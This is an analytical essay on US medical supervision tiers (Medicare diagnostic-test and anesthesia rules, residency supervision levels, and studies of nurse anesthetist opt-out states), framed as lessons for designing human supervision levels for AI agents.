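# Human supervision levels for AI agents: lessons from supervision tiers in medicine

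## What supervision tiers require in medicine

A supervision tier is a named category in a rule that sets how closely a supervisor must be involved in someone else's work. American medicine has used such tiers for decades. They determine who must be nearby when a technician runs a scan, how many operations one anesthesiologist may cover at once, and when a doctor in training may treat a patient alone. Can we judge how safe the work is from the name of its tier? The same question now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records. Graded scales of human supervision already exist for them.

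The clinical tiers come from several rulebooks, written by different bodies for different purposes. They share a vocabulary, but the meaning of a word can change from one rulebook to another.

### General, direct and personal supervision

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Its best-known supervision tiers are in a regulation on diagnostic tests, 42 CFR 410.32(b)(3). The current wording is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules, under *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*.

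Under general supervision, a physician has overall direction and control of the procedure but need not be present during it. The physician remains responsible for training the staff who perform the procedure and for maintaining the equipment. An x-ray that a technician takes with a portable machine in a patient's home needs only general supervision.

Direct supervision in an office requires the supervisor to be in the office suite, though not necessarily in the room, and immediately available to give help and direction throughout the service. *CMS makes virtual direct supervision of Level 2 diagnostic tests permanent*, by the law firm Reed Smith, gives MRI and CT scans with contrast as examples. Contrast is an injected dye that makes tissue show up on the scan. It occasionally causes a severe allergic reaction, which is one good reason to have a physician nearby.

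Personal supervision requires a physician to be in the room during the procedure. Arthrograms, which are tests that use contrast injected directly into a joint, typically require this level.

All three tiers are conditions of payment. If a clinic performs a test without the required tier, the regulation classes the test as not "reasonable and necessary", and Medicare does not cover it. How the patient fares does not affect whether the condition is met, so a contrast scan performed with no supervisor available fails it even if the scan is flawless.

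The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigns a supervision tier to each service and continues to add services. In *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*, Littrell (2026) reported two new billing codes for advance care planning, in which patients discuss what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Clinical staff may hold these conversations under direct supervision. The same rule made health and well-being coaching payable under general supervision. A conversation about end-of-life wishes therefore requires closer supervision than a chest x-ray in the patient's home. Physical danger does not explain this difference, though there may be other sound reasons for it.

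The required supervision tier also depends on the worker's credentials. If state law allows it, a certified radiologist assistant can perform a test under direct supervision that would otherwise need personal supervision. The supervision rule does not apply to a nurse practitioner whom state law authorizes to perform the test.

### How video became direct supervision

Before 2020, a supervisor had to be in the building to count as "immediately available." CMS relaxed this requirement at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for Incident To Medicare Billing* (2026), the agency temporarily accepted live two-way audio and video from March 31, 2020 to the end of 2025, and made the change permanent on January 1, 2026. The rule for 2025 had already extended the allowance by a year and made part of it permanent. According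 to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes*, CMS was still weighing patient safety and program integrity against access to care and the supply of clinicians.

According to Hall Render, another law firm, the permanent version covers diagnostic tests, cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation, and "incident-to" services, which staff carry out and the practice bills under the supervising physician's number. Reed Smith adds that a parallel rule covers tests in hospital outpatient departments. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026* and the regulation itself both call for video, so a telephone call does not count.

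The exceptions are surgical services that Medicare marks 010 (minor surgery, with 10 days of follow-up care included in the fee) or 090 (major surgery, with 90 days). Video does not satisfy direct supervision for these, so the supervisor still has to be in the office suite. CMS's reason, as quoted by the law firm Garfunkel Wild, was partly the "ability of the supervising practitioner to intervene if complications arise".

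That reason is sensible, but it also applies to services CMS did not exclude. A physician supervising by video can tell staff to give epinephrine to a patient who is reacting to contrast, but cannot give it or open an airway. CMS still allows video supervision for contrast scans and for procedures with a 0-day follow-up period, because it based the exclusion on a billing indicator that only roughly tracks risk.

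The tier kept its name through these changes. A clinic that provided direct supervision of a contrast scan in 2019 had a physician on the premises, while a clinic that provides it in 2026 may have one in another city. Anyone who compares patients under "direct supervision" across those years is comparing two different arrangements. Direct supervision never required the supervisor to watch the work, so video replaced only the supervisor's presence within walking distance.

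### Anesthesia: a scheme built on tasks

Two professions give most of the anesthesia in the United States: anesthesiologists, who are physicians, and certified registered nurse anesthetists (CRNAs), who are advanced practice nurses and sometimes work without an anesthesiologist. Medicare pays for anesthesia under a separate scheme, with payment categories that depend on what the physician did and for how many patients at once.

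The most detailed category is medical direction. The conditions appear in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, at section 415.110. For each patient, the physician must:

1. examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anesthesia plan;
3. take part in person in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where they apply;
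4. make sure that a qualified person performs whatever the physician does not;
5. monitor the course of the anesthetic at frequent intervals;
6. remain physically present and available for emergencies;
7. provide whatever care the patient needs afterward.

The physician may direct no more than four cases at a time. The general, direct and personal tiers have no such limit. CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), a revision of the manual for the contractors who process claims, specifies that patients with other insurance count toward the four.

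The manual also sets the payment. Medicare measures anesthesia in units, with a fixed number of base units for the procedure plus one unit for every 15 minutes. The last column below applies this to a two-hour operation with 5 base units, which comes to 13 units in total.

| Category | Cases at once | What the physician does | Units paid to the physician per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally performed | Usually one | Gives the whole anesthetic | 13 |
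| Medically directed | Up to four | All seven steps for every patient | 6.5 |
| Medically supervised | More than four | No fixed list of steps | 3, or 4 with documented presence at induction |
| Nurse anesthetist without medical direction | Not applicable | No medical direction | None; the nurse anesthetist bills 13 |

A physician who directs four such operations at once earns 26 units in the two hours, twice the amount for giving one anesthetic alone. Adding a fifth moves all five into the medically supervised category and cuts the total to between 15 and 20 units. The physician therefore has a strong financial reason to stop at four, and an equally strong one to record that all seven steps took place. The description of medical supervision in *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from the claims contractor Noridian, also mentions failure to complete all seven steps.

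Medical direction is far more specific than "immediately available", but it still leaves much to judgment. Neither the regulation nor the manual specifies how often "frequent intervals" must be. A directing physician may step away to deal with a short emergency nearby, place an epidural for a patient in labor, or check patients in the recovery room. If the physician leaves the immediate area of the operating suite for more than a "short" time, which the manual does not define, the cases no longer qualify and the contractor may not pay for the direction. Colleagues in a group practice may also divide the steps, so that one anesthesiologist examines the patient and another directs the case.

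To take part in Medicare, a hospital must also have a physician supervise its nurse anesthetists, unless the state's governor has opted out. The physician need not be an anesthesiologist and is often the surgeon. A nurse anesthetist can therefore correctly bill a case as done without medical direction under the billing rules, even though a physician formally supervises it under the hospital rule.

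### Residency: tiers that loosen

Residents are physicians in specialty training, and their supervision, unlike supervision under the Medicare schemes, is meant to become unnecessary. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the training programs, uses three levels of supervision: direct, indirect and oversight. ACGME's *Review Committee for Radiology Supervision Policy Guidance* (2025) defines each level. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is physically with the resident during the key portions of the encounter, or monitors it live through telecommunication. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching or listening but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly. Oversight means that the physician reviews the care and gives feedback after the resident has delivered it.

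Medicare and the ACGME define "direct" supervision differently. A supervisor who is down the hall, immediately available but not watching, provides direct supervision under Medicare's rules for diagnostic tests but indirect supervision under the ACGME's rules. Medicare's nearest equivalent to the ACGME's direct level is personal supervision. The ACGME also accepts live remote monitoring as direct supervision, whereas Medicare pays teaching physicians for a virtual presence only when the visit itself is virtual, with the patient, resident and teacher in three separate places.

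Medical training programs assign supervision levels to individual trainees. Duke University Health System's *Graduate Medical Education Supervision Policy* (2023) requires the program director to set each trainee's level with help from a competency committee, and warns against setting it automatically by year of training. Faculty assess and record which skills a resident can practice without direct supervision. A resident might be ready to do one procedure alone but need someone alongside for another. The ACGME's radiology guidance suggests that such decisions could rest on committee discussions, logs of completed cases, exams, and ratings of how far the faculty would entrust a resident with a given activity.

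Some limits apply however skilled the resident is. Each Duke program must list the situations in which a supervisor must be physically present at any level of training, and the changes in a patient's condition that the trainee must report to the attending physician. The ACGME requirements that Duke quotes also allow closer supervision when a case is complex, urgent or unusually risky, even for a resident who has handled the same condition before.

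### Location, activity and risk

A supervision tier could be based on where the supervisor is, what the supervisor does, or how much danger the patient is in. These can vary independently, and the schemes differ in which one they use.

Medicare's tiers for diagnostic tests are mainly based on where the physician is and, since March 2020, also on remote connection. A physician who does paperwork in the next office throughout a contrast scan fully satisfies direct supervision. Medical direction is mainly based on what the physician does, though physical presence is one of the requirements. The residency levels are also based on what the supervisor does, and they differ in whether the supervisor watches, stands by or reviews afterward.

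A supervising physician's location and activity probably protect patients in different ways. A physician who is nearby can respond sooner when something goes wrong. A physician who examined the patient and wrote the plan may have prevented the problem, and can do that without being near the operating room an hour later. If closer supervision turns out to improve outcomes, it will matter a great deal which of the two caused the improvement, and we won't be able to tell from the tier's name.

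The definitions of general, direct and personal supervision do not include risk, but risk enters into the choice of tier for a service. Where regulators reserve the closest tiers for the most hazardous procedures, closely supervised patients will tend to do worse than loosely supervised ones, even if every supervisor does some good. Comparing outcomes across tiers is therefore informative about supervision only if the patients and procedures were otherwise alike.

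### Required and delivered supervision

Everything above describes required supervision, which is what the rules require. Delivered supervision is what the supervisor actually did. Only delivered supervision can benefit a patient, but regulators mostly write requirements and researchers mostly study them.

Operations under the same supervision requirement can differ in whether an anesthesiologist directs the anesthesia. *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (Silber 2000) used bills to classify Medicare cases from 1991 to 1994 among older surgical patients in Pennsylvania. Medicare's hospital rule applied throughout, so a physician of some kind ostensibly supervised every operation. According to the bills, an anesthesiologist personally gave or medically directed the anesthesia in 194,430 cases, and no anesthesiologist did either in the other 23,010, about one case in ten.

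Even that figure measures billing, which may not match the supervision a patient received. In 61% of the "undirected" cases, nobody had billed separately for the anesthesia, and some of those patients may have had a hospital-employed physician with them throughout. Silber therefore called for studies that use patients' charts to confirm the billing results.

For medical direction, the regulation has the physician alone document in the chart that the conditions were met, so the main evidence of supervision comes from the person paid to provide it. Contractors review samples of these claims and may ask for the names of the procedures and of the anesthetists involved. A physician who cannot produce the paperwork must attach it to every later claim before Medicare will pay. These reviews can catch missing records but have little chance of catching false ones. Under Duke's policy, trainees who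 think their supervision was inadequate can also report it through the hospital's safety reporting system. Medicare's regulations on diagnostic tests and medical direction give the technician or the nurse anesthetist no comparable channel.

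## What happened when supervision requirements were lifted or lowered

Some US states have dropped the supervision requirement for nurse anesthetists and others have kept it, so comparing their results can help show whether the requirement protects patients. This is not a proper experiment, because governors chose which states would drop the requirement. But more than half the states have now dropped it, and the oldest exemption dates from 2001.

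### The opt-out rule

*No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) reports that in December 1997 Medicare's administrators proposed to stop requiring physician supervision of nurse anesthetists and to leave the matter to state law. They later cited a lack of evidence for the requirement. Anesthesiologists objected that they provided better care. The final rule of November 13, 2001 was a compromise that kept the requirement but let governors exempt their states by sending CMS a letter.

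In the letter, the governor attests that they have consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, and that opting out is in the citizens' best interests and consistent with state law. The exemption takes effect when the governor submits the letter. CMS said it would take these letters "on face value, with no independent CMS scrutiny", according to the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026). A governor can withdraw an opt-out just as easily. Montana's governor withdrew the state's opt-out in May 2005 and restored it a month later.

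Fourteen states, most of them rural, opted out between December 2001 and June 2005. California followed in 2009, Colorado in 2010 and Kentucky in 2012. Arizona was next, in March 2020, and nine more states have followed, most recently Vermont on July 2, 2026, and Ohio on July 10, which brought the total to 27. The exemptions in Utah and Wyoming cover only certain small or rural hospitals, as Colorado's did until 2023. Guam has also opted out.

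The District of Columbia has probably joined them. In an August 2026 letter posted by the oral surgeons' association (AAOMS, 2026), twelve medical groups urged Mayor Muriel Bowser not to opt out. On September 21, AANA's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care* (2026) described Bowser as the latest to remove barriers to care by nurse anesthetists.

The federal requirement may be under review. In 2025, AANA asked the Department of Health and Human Services to rescind it. In December 2026, Targeted News Service listed a public comment on a proposed CMS rule (CMS-3484-P) from an anesthesiologist at the University of Alabama, who argued for keeping the requirement.

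In 2001, CMS also promised that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, would compare anesthesia outcomes in opt-out states with outcomes elsewhere. As far as AANA knew, the agency had not started the study as of July 2026. That left the question largely to researchers with ties to one profession or the other.

### What an opt-out leaves in force

An opt-out removes only one federal condition. The same federal regulations separately require nurse anesthetists to comply with state licensing rules, as the Arizona Attorney General has noted. *The 27 states where CRNAs don't need physician supervision* (Becker's ASC) explains that a state can therefore opt out and still require supervision under its own nursing or medical law. Hospitals can also require supervision. When the Colorado Supreme Court upheld that state's opt-out, the American Hospital Association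 (AHA, 2015) noted that each facility would develop its own rules in consultation with its medical staff.

In 2024, the District of Columbia dropped its local requirement that nurse anesthetists collaborate with a physician (AANA, *Washington DC Patients Now Have Increased Access to Affordable, Quality Anesthesia Care*, 2024). The federal supervision requirement still applied there two years later.

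The number of states that require supervision depends on which terms and rules count. By AANA's tally, 45 states have no physician "supervision" requirement in their nursing or medical laws. The number falls to 38 if "direction" also counts, and to 33 if hospital licensing rules are included too. Beck (2026), an anesthesiologist, maintains in *Opt-out states and physician-led anesthesia care explained* that nearly all states require supervision or some other oversight. Beck also counts collaboration, coordination and delegation, so both counts could be right.

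Governors have also differed over whether a state law requiring collaboration allows an opt-out from physician supervision. An Ohio law that took effect on June 8, 2026 replaced "supervision" with "collaboration" with a physician, dentist or podiatrist. Governor Mike DeWine cited the change as the reason an opt-out was now appropriate, according to AANA's *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs* (2026). Mississippi law calls for a "collaborative/consultative relationship", and Governor Phil Bryant concluded that opting out would be inconsistent with it, according to AMA's *Governor’s move promotes anesthesia patient safety*. CMS leaves that judgment to the governor, so either conclusion is valid.

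Two hospitals in Modesto, California, learned in 2024 that the state's opt-out from the federal supervision requirement, then about 15 years old, did not exempt them from Medicare's general conditions for anesthesia services. At Stanislaus Surgical Hospital, the governing body had appointed nurse anesthetists to the medical staff as independent practitioners with full authority to prescribe, diagnose and treat. According to the federal statement of deficiencies, as quoted by AAOMS, this violated both the hospital's bylaws and California law. Medicare removed the hospital from the program that April, but anesthesia was only part of the 377-page inspection report.

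Surveyors found worse problems at the second hospital, Doctors Medical Center, which had also let nurse anesthetists diagnose and treat patients without a physician's order setting out the treatment. According to Beck's account of the inspection report, they found "serious actual harm" to one patient and potential harm to three others from nurse anesthetists practicing outside their legal scope. They declared "immediate jeopardy", one of the most serious findings a hospital can receive.

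The medical groups that wrote to Bowser cite Modesto as a warning about reduced physician oversight. Patients were harmed there, and the surveyors tied the harm to nurse anesthetists exceeding their authority. But the cases come from two hospitals that broke state law, so they can't be used to estimate how often patients are harmed at hospitals that follow it, with or without a supervising physician. The cases do show that a state can opt out and still require considerable physician involvement. Any study that sorts patients by their state's opt-out status is therefore using a measure only loosely related to supervision.

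### The study both professions argue about

Dulisse and Cromwell, health economists at the Research Triangle Institute, carried out the main study of patient outcomes. They took sole responsibility for the data and conclusions. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists, as AANA was then called, funded the study.

The study used a 5% sample of Medicare beneficiaries from 1999 to 2005. After exclusions, the sample included 481,440 surgical hospitalizations. Of these, 68,744 were in the fourteen states that opted out during those years, but only 26,876 of those took place after the state had opted out.

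Bills do not record who was in the operating room, so the study inferred it from billing claims. A case counted as "team" if the anesthesiologist's or nurse anesthetist's claim carried a code for supervision or direction of the nurse anesthetist. It counted as "nurse anesthetist solo" if a nurse anesthetist billed and no anesthesiologist did. The remaining cases with an anesthesiologist's bill counted as "anesthesiologist solo".

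Roughly a third of the original discharges had no anesthesia bill. Most of those were for procedures that often need no anesthetist, such as inserting a pacemaker lead. The authors dropped discharges without a bill unless the operation took place in a "pass-through" hospital, where Medicare pays for nurse anesthetists through the hospital's own bill. In those cases, they assumed that a nurse anesthetist had worked alone. That is a reasonable guess, but it may have put some patients who had no anesthetist into the solo group.

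The study measured two outcomes: death in the hospital from any cause, and whether the patient had any of seven complications, including respiratory failure, a collapsed lung caused by treatment, and problems with the anesthetic itself. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race, year, the highest-risk types of surgery, and the procedure's base units, which are a rough measure of complexity. It had no direct measure of how sick each patient was before surgery.

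The table gives their odds ratios relative to patients of anesthesiologists working alone in states that had not opted out. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of death or complications than in that group.

| Outcome and provider | Other states | Opt-out states, before | Opt-out states, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death: anesthesiologist solo | 1.00 | 0.797 | 0.788 |
| Death: nurse anesthetist solo | 0.899 | 0.651 | 0.689 |
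| Death: team | 0.959 | 0.708 | 0.565 |
| Complications: anesthesiologist solo | 1.00 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Complications: nurse anesthetist solo | 0.992 | 0.798 | 0.813 |
| Complications: team | 1.067 | 0.927 | 0.903 |

For nurse anesthetists working alone, the odds ratio for death rose from 0.651 before opt-out to 0.689 after, and the odds ratio for complications rose from 0.798 to 0.813. In the opt-out states, none of the differences in mortality between the two periods was statistically significant. Dulisse and Cromwell concluded that the policy had not compromised safety and recommended that CMS let nurse anesthetists in every state work without supervision.

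Caution is needed because opt-out states already had lower odds of death in the "before" column, when Medicare still required supervision there. The odds were lower even when an anesthesiologist gave the whole anesthetic, which supervision of nurse anesthetists cannot explain. The authors suspected an unmeasured difference between the states, perhaps related to how rural the opt-out states were, and noted that rural hospitals refer difficult operations to city hospitals.

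Transfers after surgery could distort the comparison further. The claims gave dates only to the nearest quarter, so the study excluded patients with more than one hospitalization in a quarter. If a patient has surgery at a small hospital and dies after a transfer to a larger one, the patient is either excluded from the data or counted as leaving the first hospital alive. Either way, the death does not count against the first hospital. This probably makes small rural hospitals, where nurse anesthetists often work alone, look safer than they are. It matters less for the before-and-after comparison, unless transfer habits changed at the same time.

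The table also shows a change that the paper does not discuss. Before opt-out, patients of nurse anesthetists working alone had slightly lower odds of death than patients of teams in the same states. Afterward their odds were about 22% higher, mostly because the odds for team patients fell. This is weak evidence, because the solo group after opt-out had only about 6,000 patients and perhaps 130 deaths, and the yearly death rates vary widely. For anesthesiologists working alone in opt-out states, the adjusted rate fell from 3.82% in 2004 to 1.32% in 2005, which is too large a drop in one year to reflect a real improvement in safety.

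### Why the opt-out could hardly show up in death rates

A bigger problem is that the opt-outs barely changed who gave the anesthetic. The next table shows the percentage of surgical cases under each arrangement.

| Provider | Opt-out states: 1999 | 2001 | 2005 | Other states: 1999 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist solo | 17.6 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Anesthesiologist solo | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 41.5 |
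| Team | 41.7 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

Solo work by nurse anesthetists grew by 4.9 percentage points in opt-out states and by 5.0 points elsewhere. More than half of the growth in opt-out states had occurred by 2001, and the first state opted out in December of that year. Teams became less common in opt-out states, but compared with the trend elsewhere, their cases went to anesthesiologists working alone. Dulisse and Cromwell wrote that the rise in solo work could not be attributed "wholly, if at all" to the policy.

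A "solo" case is one for which no anesthesiologist billed, which doesn't mean that no physician supervised it. Before opt-out, a physician, usually the surgeon, still had to supervise these cases. Afterward, surgeons may have continued to supervise because state law or the hospital required it. Or they may never have supervised much, since, according to the paper, surgeons now largely defer to the anesthetist during the operation. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

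Suppose that having no anesthesiologist adds 2.5 deaths per 1,000 patients, the estimate from Silber's Pennsylvania study. Suppose too that an opt-out moves 5% of all surgical patients into that situation, which is a high figure given the table. The state's overall death rate among surgical patients would then rise by 5% of 2.5, or 0.125 deaths per 1,000. A starting rate of 25 deaths per 1,000 would become 25.125.

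How many patients would a study need to see that? The standard approximation for comparing two equal groups is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of patients in each group, p is the death rate and d is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.025 and d = 0.000125, n comes to about 24.5 million.

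| Share of patients who lose the anesthesiologist | Change in the state's death rate, per 1,000 | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 61,000 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 million |
| 5% | 0.125 | 24.5 million |

The required number of patients is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so cutting the affected share by a factor of 20 multiplies that number by 400. Even with every Medicare record instead of a 5% sample, the fourteen opt-out states would have needed about 125 years to supply one group of that size.

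With 41,868 patients before opt-out and 26,876 after, a simple comparison could reliably detect a change of about 3.4 deaths per 1,000. To cause a change that large, a 5-point shift in practice would have to add about 68 deaths per 1,000 affected patients to the usual 25. The study can therefore rule out a very large effect, but not one of the size Silber reported, or even several times larger.

Comparing only the patients of nurse anesthetists working alone, before and after the opt-out, avoids the dilution, but the group is small enough for chance to move the difference by about 5 deaths per 1,000 in either direction. This comparison can also show, at most, the effect of losing the surgeon's supervision, because these patients had no anesthesiologist before the opt-out either.

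Dulisse and Cromwell's narrower conclusion about the opt-outs is reasonable, since the opt-outs probably did little harm by 2005 if they changed little in practice. But Dulisse and Cromwell also recommended that nurse anesthetists everywhere work without supervision. That recommendation needs evidence that supervision itself makes no difference, which the opt-outs could not provide.

### Work patterns, access and cost

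Later studies suggest that practice continued to change very little. *Effects of Opting-Out from Federal Nurse Anesthetists' Supervision Requirements* (Baird, O'Donnell and Martsolf, 2020) studied California, the largest state to opt out. It used two national surveys of American Society of Anesthesiologists members to compare changes in the working weeks of California anesthesiologists with changes among similar anesthesiologists elsewhere. RAND, a research institute, lists the paper but names no funder in its summary.

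After California opted out, anesthesiologists there reported no change in their total hours or in the hours they spent supervising nurse anesthetists. Supervising hours should have fallen if opting out had removed much supervision. The anesthesiologists did report spending fewer hours on direct patient care. Their work also shifted toward the operating room and away from care after surgery, and a larger share of the cases they supervised involved residents. These changes are small and come from anesthesiologists' own reports about a single state, but they fit the billing data.

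Most governors who opted out gave access to care as their main reason. If the rule had been holding nurse anesthetists back, lifting it should have let hospitals offer more surgery. Eric Sun and colleagues tested this in two 2016 studies and found no significant effect in either, as summarized in *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017). In one, they tested whether more of the patients admitted with appendicitis, a blocked bowel, bile duct stones or a hip fracture received a procedure after their state opted out. In the other, they compared Medicare patients' use of anesthesia in the three years before and after.

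Schneider and colleagues then studied surgery in general, using national hospital data from 1998 to 2011 and following the same hospitals over time to control for fixed differences between them. Opting out was associated with about 40 more inpatient operations per hospital per year, a 1.8% increase that could easily be due to chance. For outpatient surgery, they compared California, Colorado and Kentucky with Florida, Maryland and New Jersey. Total outpatient volume did not change significantly, but volume at freestanding surgery centers fell by about 23%.

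Thomas Miller, who worked for ASA, co-wrote both of Sun's 2016 studies and Schneider's. ASA campaigns against opt-outs, so that connection deserves the same weight as AANA's funding of Dulisse and Cromwell. The null results on access are still believable, partly because AANA's own study is consistent with them. If no more nurse anesthetists work alone than would have without an opt-out, there is little reason to expect more surgery. More recent work agrees, at least as AAOMS presents it in its letter, which cites seven studies since 2016, including a 2023 paper that found no evidence that practice independence increased the use of nurse anesthetists.

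Schneider's result on cost is harder to believe. Inpatient stays cost $1,815 (about 8.7%) more after opt-out, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that nurse anesthetists take longer and that their patients have more complications. The dilution argument applies here too. If opt-out changed who gave the anesthesia in 5% of operations, each of those would have had to cost about $36,000 more to raise the average by $1,815, but the paper's percentage implies that a whole stay cost only about $21,000.

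The increase also came mostly from California and Colorado. In the thirteen states the paper groups as early adopters, the rise was $645 and not statistically significant. Colorado's opt-out then covered only critical access and certain rural hospitals, but the model, as the paper describes it, treats every hospital in the state as exempt. Something else was probably pushing up costs in those two states. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot rule out other changes over time, and it calls the opt-out variable a "black box" because it does not measure whether anyone's work changed.

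### How the two professions read the evidence

AANA tells regulators that the 2010 study found no difference in outcomes between states that opted out and states that kept the requirement. In a letter congratulating CMS administrator Mehmet Oz, AANA called the evidence for the safety of independent practice overwhelming. ASA (2026) promotes Beck's description of the opt-out as a "failed experiment that undermines patient safety".

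The first of AANA's claims doesn't quite match what the study found, because mortality did differ between the two groups of states. It was lower in the opt-out states before any of them had opted out. More importantly, mortality did not change significantly afterward, but the study was far too small for that to be reassuring about supervision itself. AANA's announcements also present each new opt-out as a gain in access for patients, but the study it paid for found no sign that the policy led more nurse anesthetists to work on their own.

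ASA's position has a similar problem. Beck argues that an opt-out doesn't change what nurse anesthetists do unless the state also amends its own law, which is a fair reading of the rules and fits most of the data. But if that is true, the opt-out alone can hardly have undermined patient safety, and no study of opt-outs has found that it did. Evidence that opt-outs fail to improve access doesn't show that they are dangerous either.

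The physicians' claim that the promised benefits have not appeared is better supported, although it is also weak evidence about whether supervision works. AAOMS points out that Medicare generally pays the same total for an anesthetic whether or not a physician directs it, so removing the physician saves Medicare nothing. A hospital might save on salaries, but none of these studies measured that.

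We might learn more from the newer opt-outs. Ohio loosened its own law a month before the governor's letter, so practice may change more there than it did in the early states. A useful study would first check billing records to see whether practice had changed, then follow the patients whose care was different. Averaging over all surgical patients in the state would again hide any effect.

### Outpatient treatment in 2020

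Medicare made a broader change on January 1, 2020, with far less argument. Until then, most hospital outpatient treatments, such as infusions and wound care, required direct supervision by default. CMS's 2020 payment rule lowered the default to general supervision, so a physician no longer had to be immediately available. Cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation continued to require direct supervision, and hospitals could still require closer supervision for any treatment they considered risky.

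CMS gave several reasons. For most of the previous decade, Medicare's contractors had not enforced direct supervision at critical access hospitals and small rural hospitals, which struggled to find the staff for it. Larger hospitals still had to comply, so the same treatment was in effect subject to two standards. CMS also said it had seen no data suggesting that care at the exempt hospitals had suffered. It considered direct supervision a burden, and it noted that other Medicare rules already made physicians responsible for hospital patients.

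The absence of data showing harm is weak evidence of safety. A hospital's bill for an infusion doesn't record how close the nearest physician was, so nobody could have found a problem by reviewing claims. CMS did not report comparing patient outcomes at the exempt hospitals with those elsewhere, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison since the rule changed.

Researchers could test whether lowering the requirement did harm by comparing large hospitals, which went from direct to general supervision in 2020, with small rural hospitals, which had in practice worked under general supervision for years. If the change did harm, outcomes for the same treatments should have worsened at the large hospitals relative to the small ones. Data from the first years are hard to use because the COVID-19 pandemic arrived within three months and disrupted the two kinds of hospital differently.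 Many large hospitals also have physicians in the building at all hours, whatever the rule requires. Outpatient departments away from the main hospital would be better to study, because a physician there might actually have gone home.

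## What comparisons of individual surgical cases show

Researchers can sort surgical patients by who gave or directed the anesthetic, instead of averaging over every surgical patient in a state. This avoids the dilution that left the opt-out studies unable to detect a plausible effect. But the arrangement for each patient often depended on how sick the patient was or which hospital was nearby.

That choice can badly distort a comparison. In 1954, Beecher and Todd reported on almost 600,000 anesthetics at ten institutions. According to *Surgical Mortality and Type of Anesthesia Provider* (Pine, Holt and Lou, 2003), their study found substantially higher mortality when an anesthesiologist gave the anesthetic than when a nurse anesthetist did. The two groups of patients had similar health ratings, so Beecher and Todd concluded that the anesthesiologists' cases were harder in ways the ratings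 missed.

### The Pennsylvania study

The main evidence that an anesthesiologist's involvement saves lives comes from Silber's Pennsylvania study, which covered general and orthopedic surgery at 245 hospitals. It compared 194,430 cases in which an anesthesiologist gave or directed the anesthesia with 23,010 "undirected" cases. It adjusted for 64 patient characteristics, 42 types of procedure and 11 hospital characteristics, such as size and nurse staffing. The table shows the results after these adjustments.

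| Outcome | Odds ratio, undirected against directed | Excess in undirected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of admission | 1.08 | 2.5 per 1,000 patients |
| Failure to rescue | 1.10 | 6.9 per 1,000 patients with complications |
| Complication in the hospital | 1.00 | None |

Failure to rescue is the share of patients with a complication who then die. The adjusted death rates were 3.49% for directed cases and 3.74% for undirected ones, according to Silber's testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Competition and Safety in the Delivery of Anesthesia Services* (2001), the record of a June 2000 hearing. If the lack of direction caused the difference, it accounted for about one in 15 deaths among the undirected patients.

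That would be a serious number of deaths, but the statistical margin is small. In a simple comparison of groups this size, chance alone could move the difference by about 2.6 deaths per 1,000 in either direction. The whole excess is about 58 deaths over four years.

It is also unclear what these patients lacked. Besides the 61% with no anesthesia bill, the undirected group had about 9,000 billed cases, and these were also a mixture. According to Silber's policy brief, they included cases in which a nurse anesthetist worked and no physician billed, cases directed by another kind of physician, and cases that an anesthesiologist supervised without meeting the conditions for medical direction. The "undirected" group could therefore include patients whose anesthesiologist was covering five operating rooms.

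The directed group included both anesthesiologists who gave the whole anesthetic themselves and those who directed a nurse anesthetist or resident, so the study can't separate the benefit of a supervisor from the benefit of having a physician do the work. It also doesn't compare supervised nurse anesthetists with unsupervised ones, because every case nominally had a supervising physician.

### Objections and replies

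Michael Fallacaro, who chaired the nurse anesthesia department at Virginia Commonwealth University, raised several objections at the Senate hearing. The full paper would not be published for another three weeks, so he was working from the abstract.

One objection was that the death rates were implausibly high. The Institute of Medicine had put anesthesia deaths at about one per 200,000 to 300,000 anesthetics, whereas 2.5 per 1,000 is one in 400. Silber replied that the low figure covers only deaths during the operation or in the first 24 hours. Intensive care often keeps patients alive longer than that, even when the fatal problem began in the operating room. This is a good reason to count deaths over 30 days, but most of those deaths have nothing to do with anesthesia, so small differences in how sick the patients were can affect the death rate more than the anesthetic does.

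Fallacaro also objected to how the study classified patients who had several procedures. According to the abstract, a patient counted as undirected if a non-anesthesiologist supervised the nurse anesthetist during any of the procedures. Pine and colleagues later made a similar criticism. A patient might have a major operation under an anesthesiologist's direction, deteriorate, and then have only a nurse anesthetist for a minor procedure to relieve symptoms. If the patient died, the study would count the death in the undirected group. That group had only about 58 excess deaths in total, so misclassifying a thousand or so very sick patients could account for all of them.

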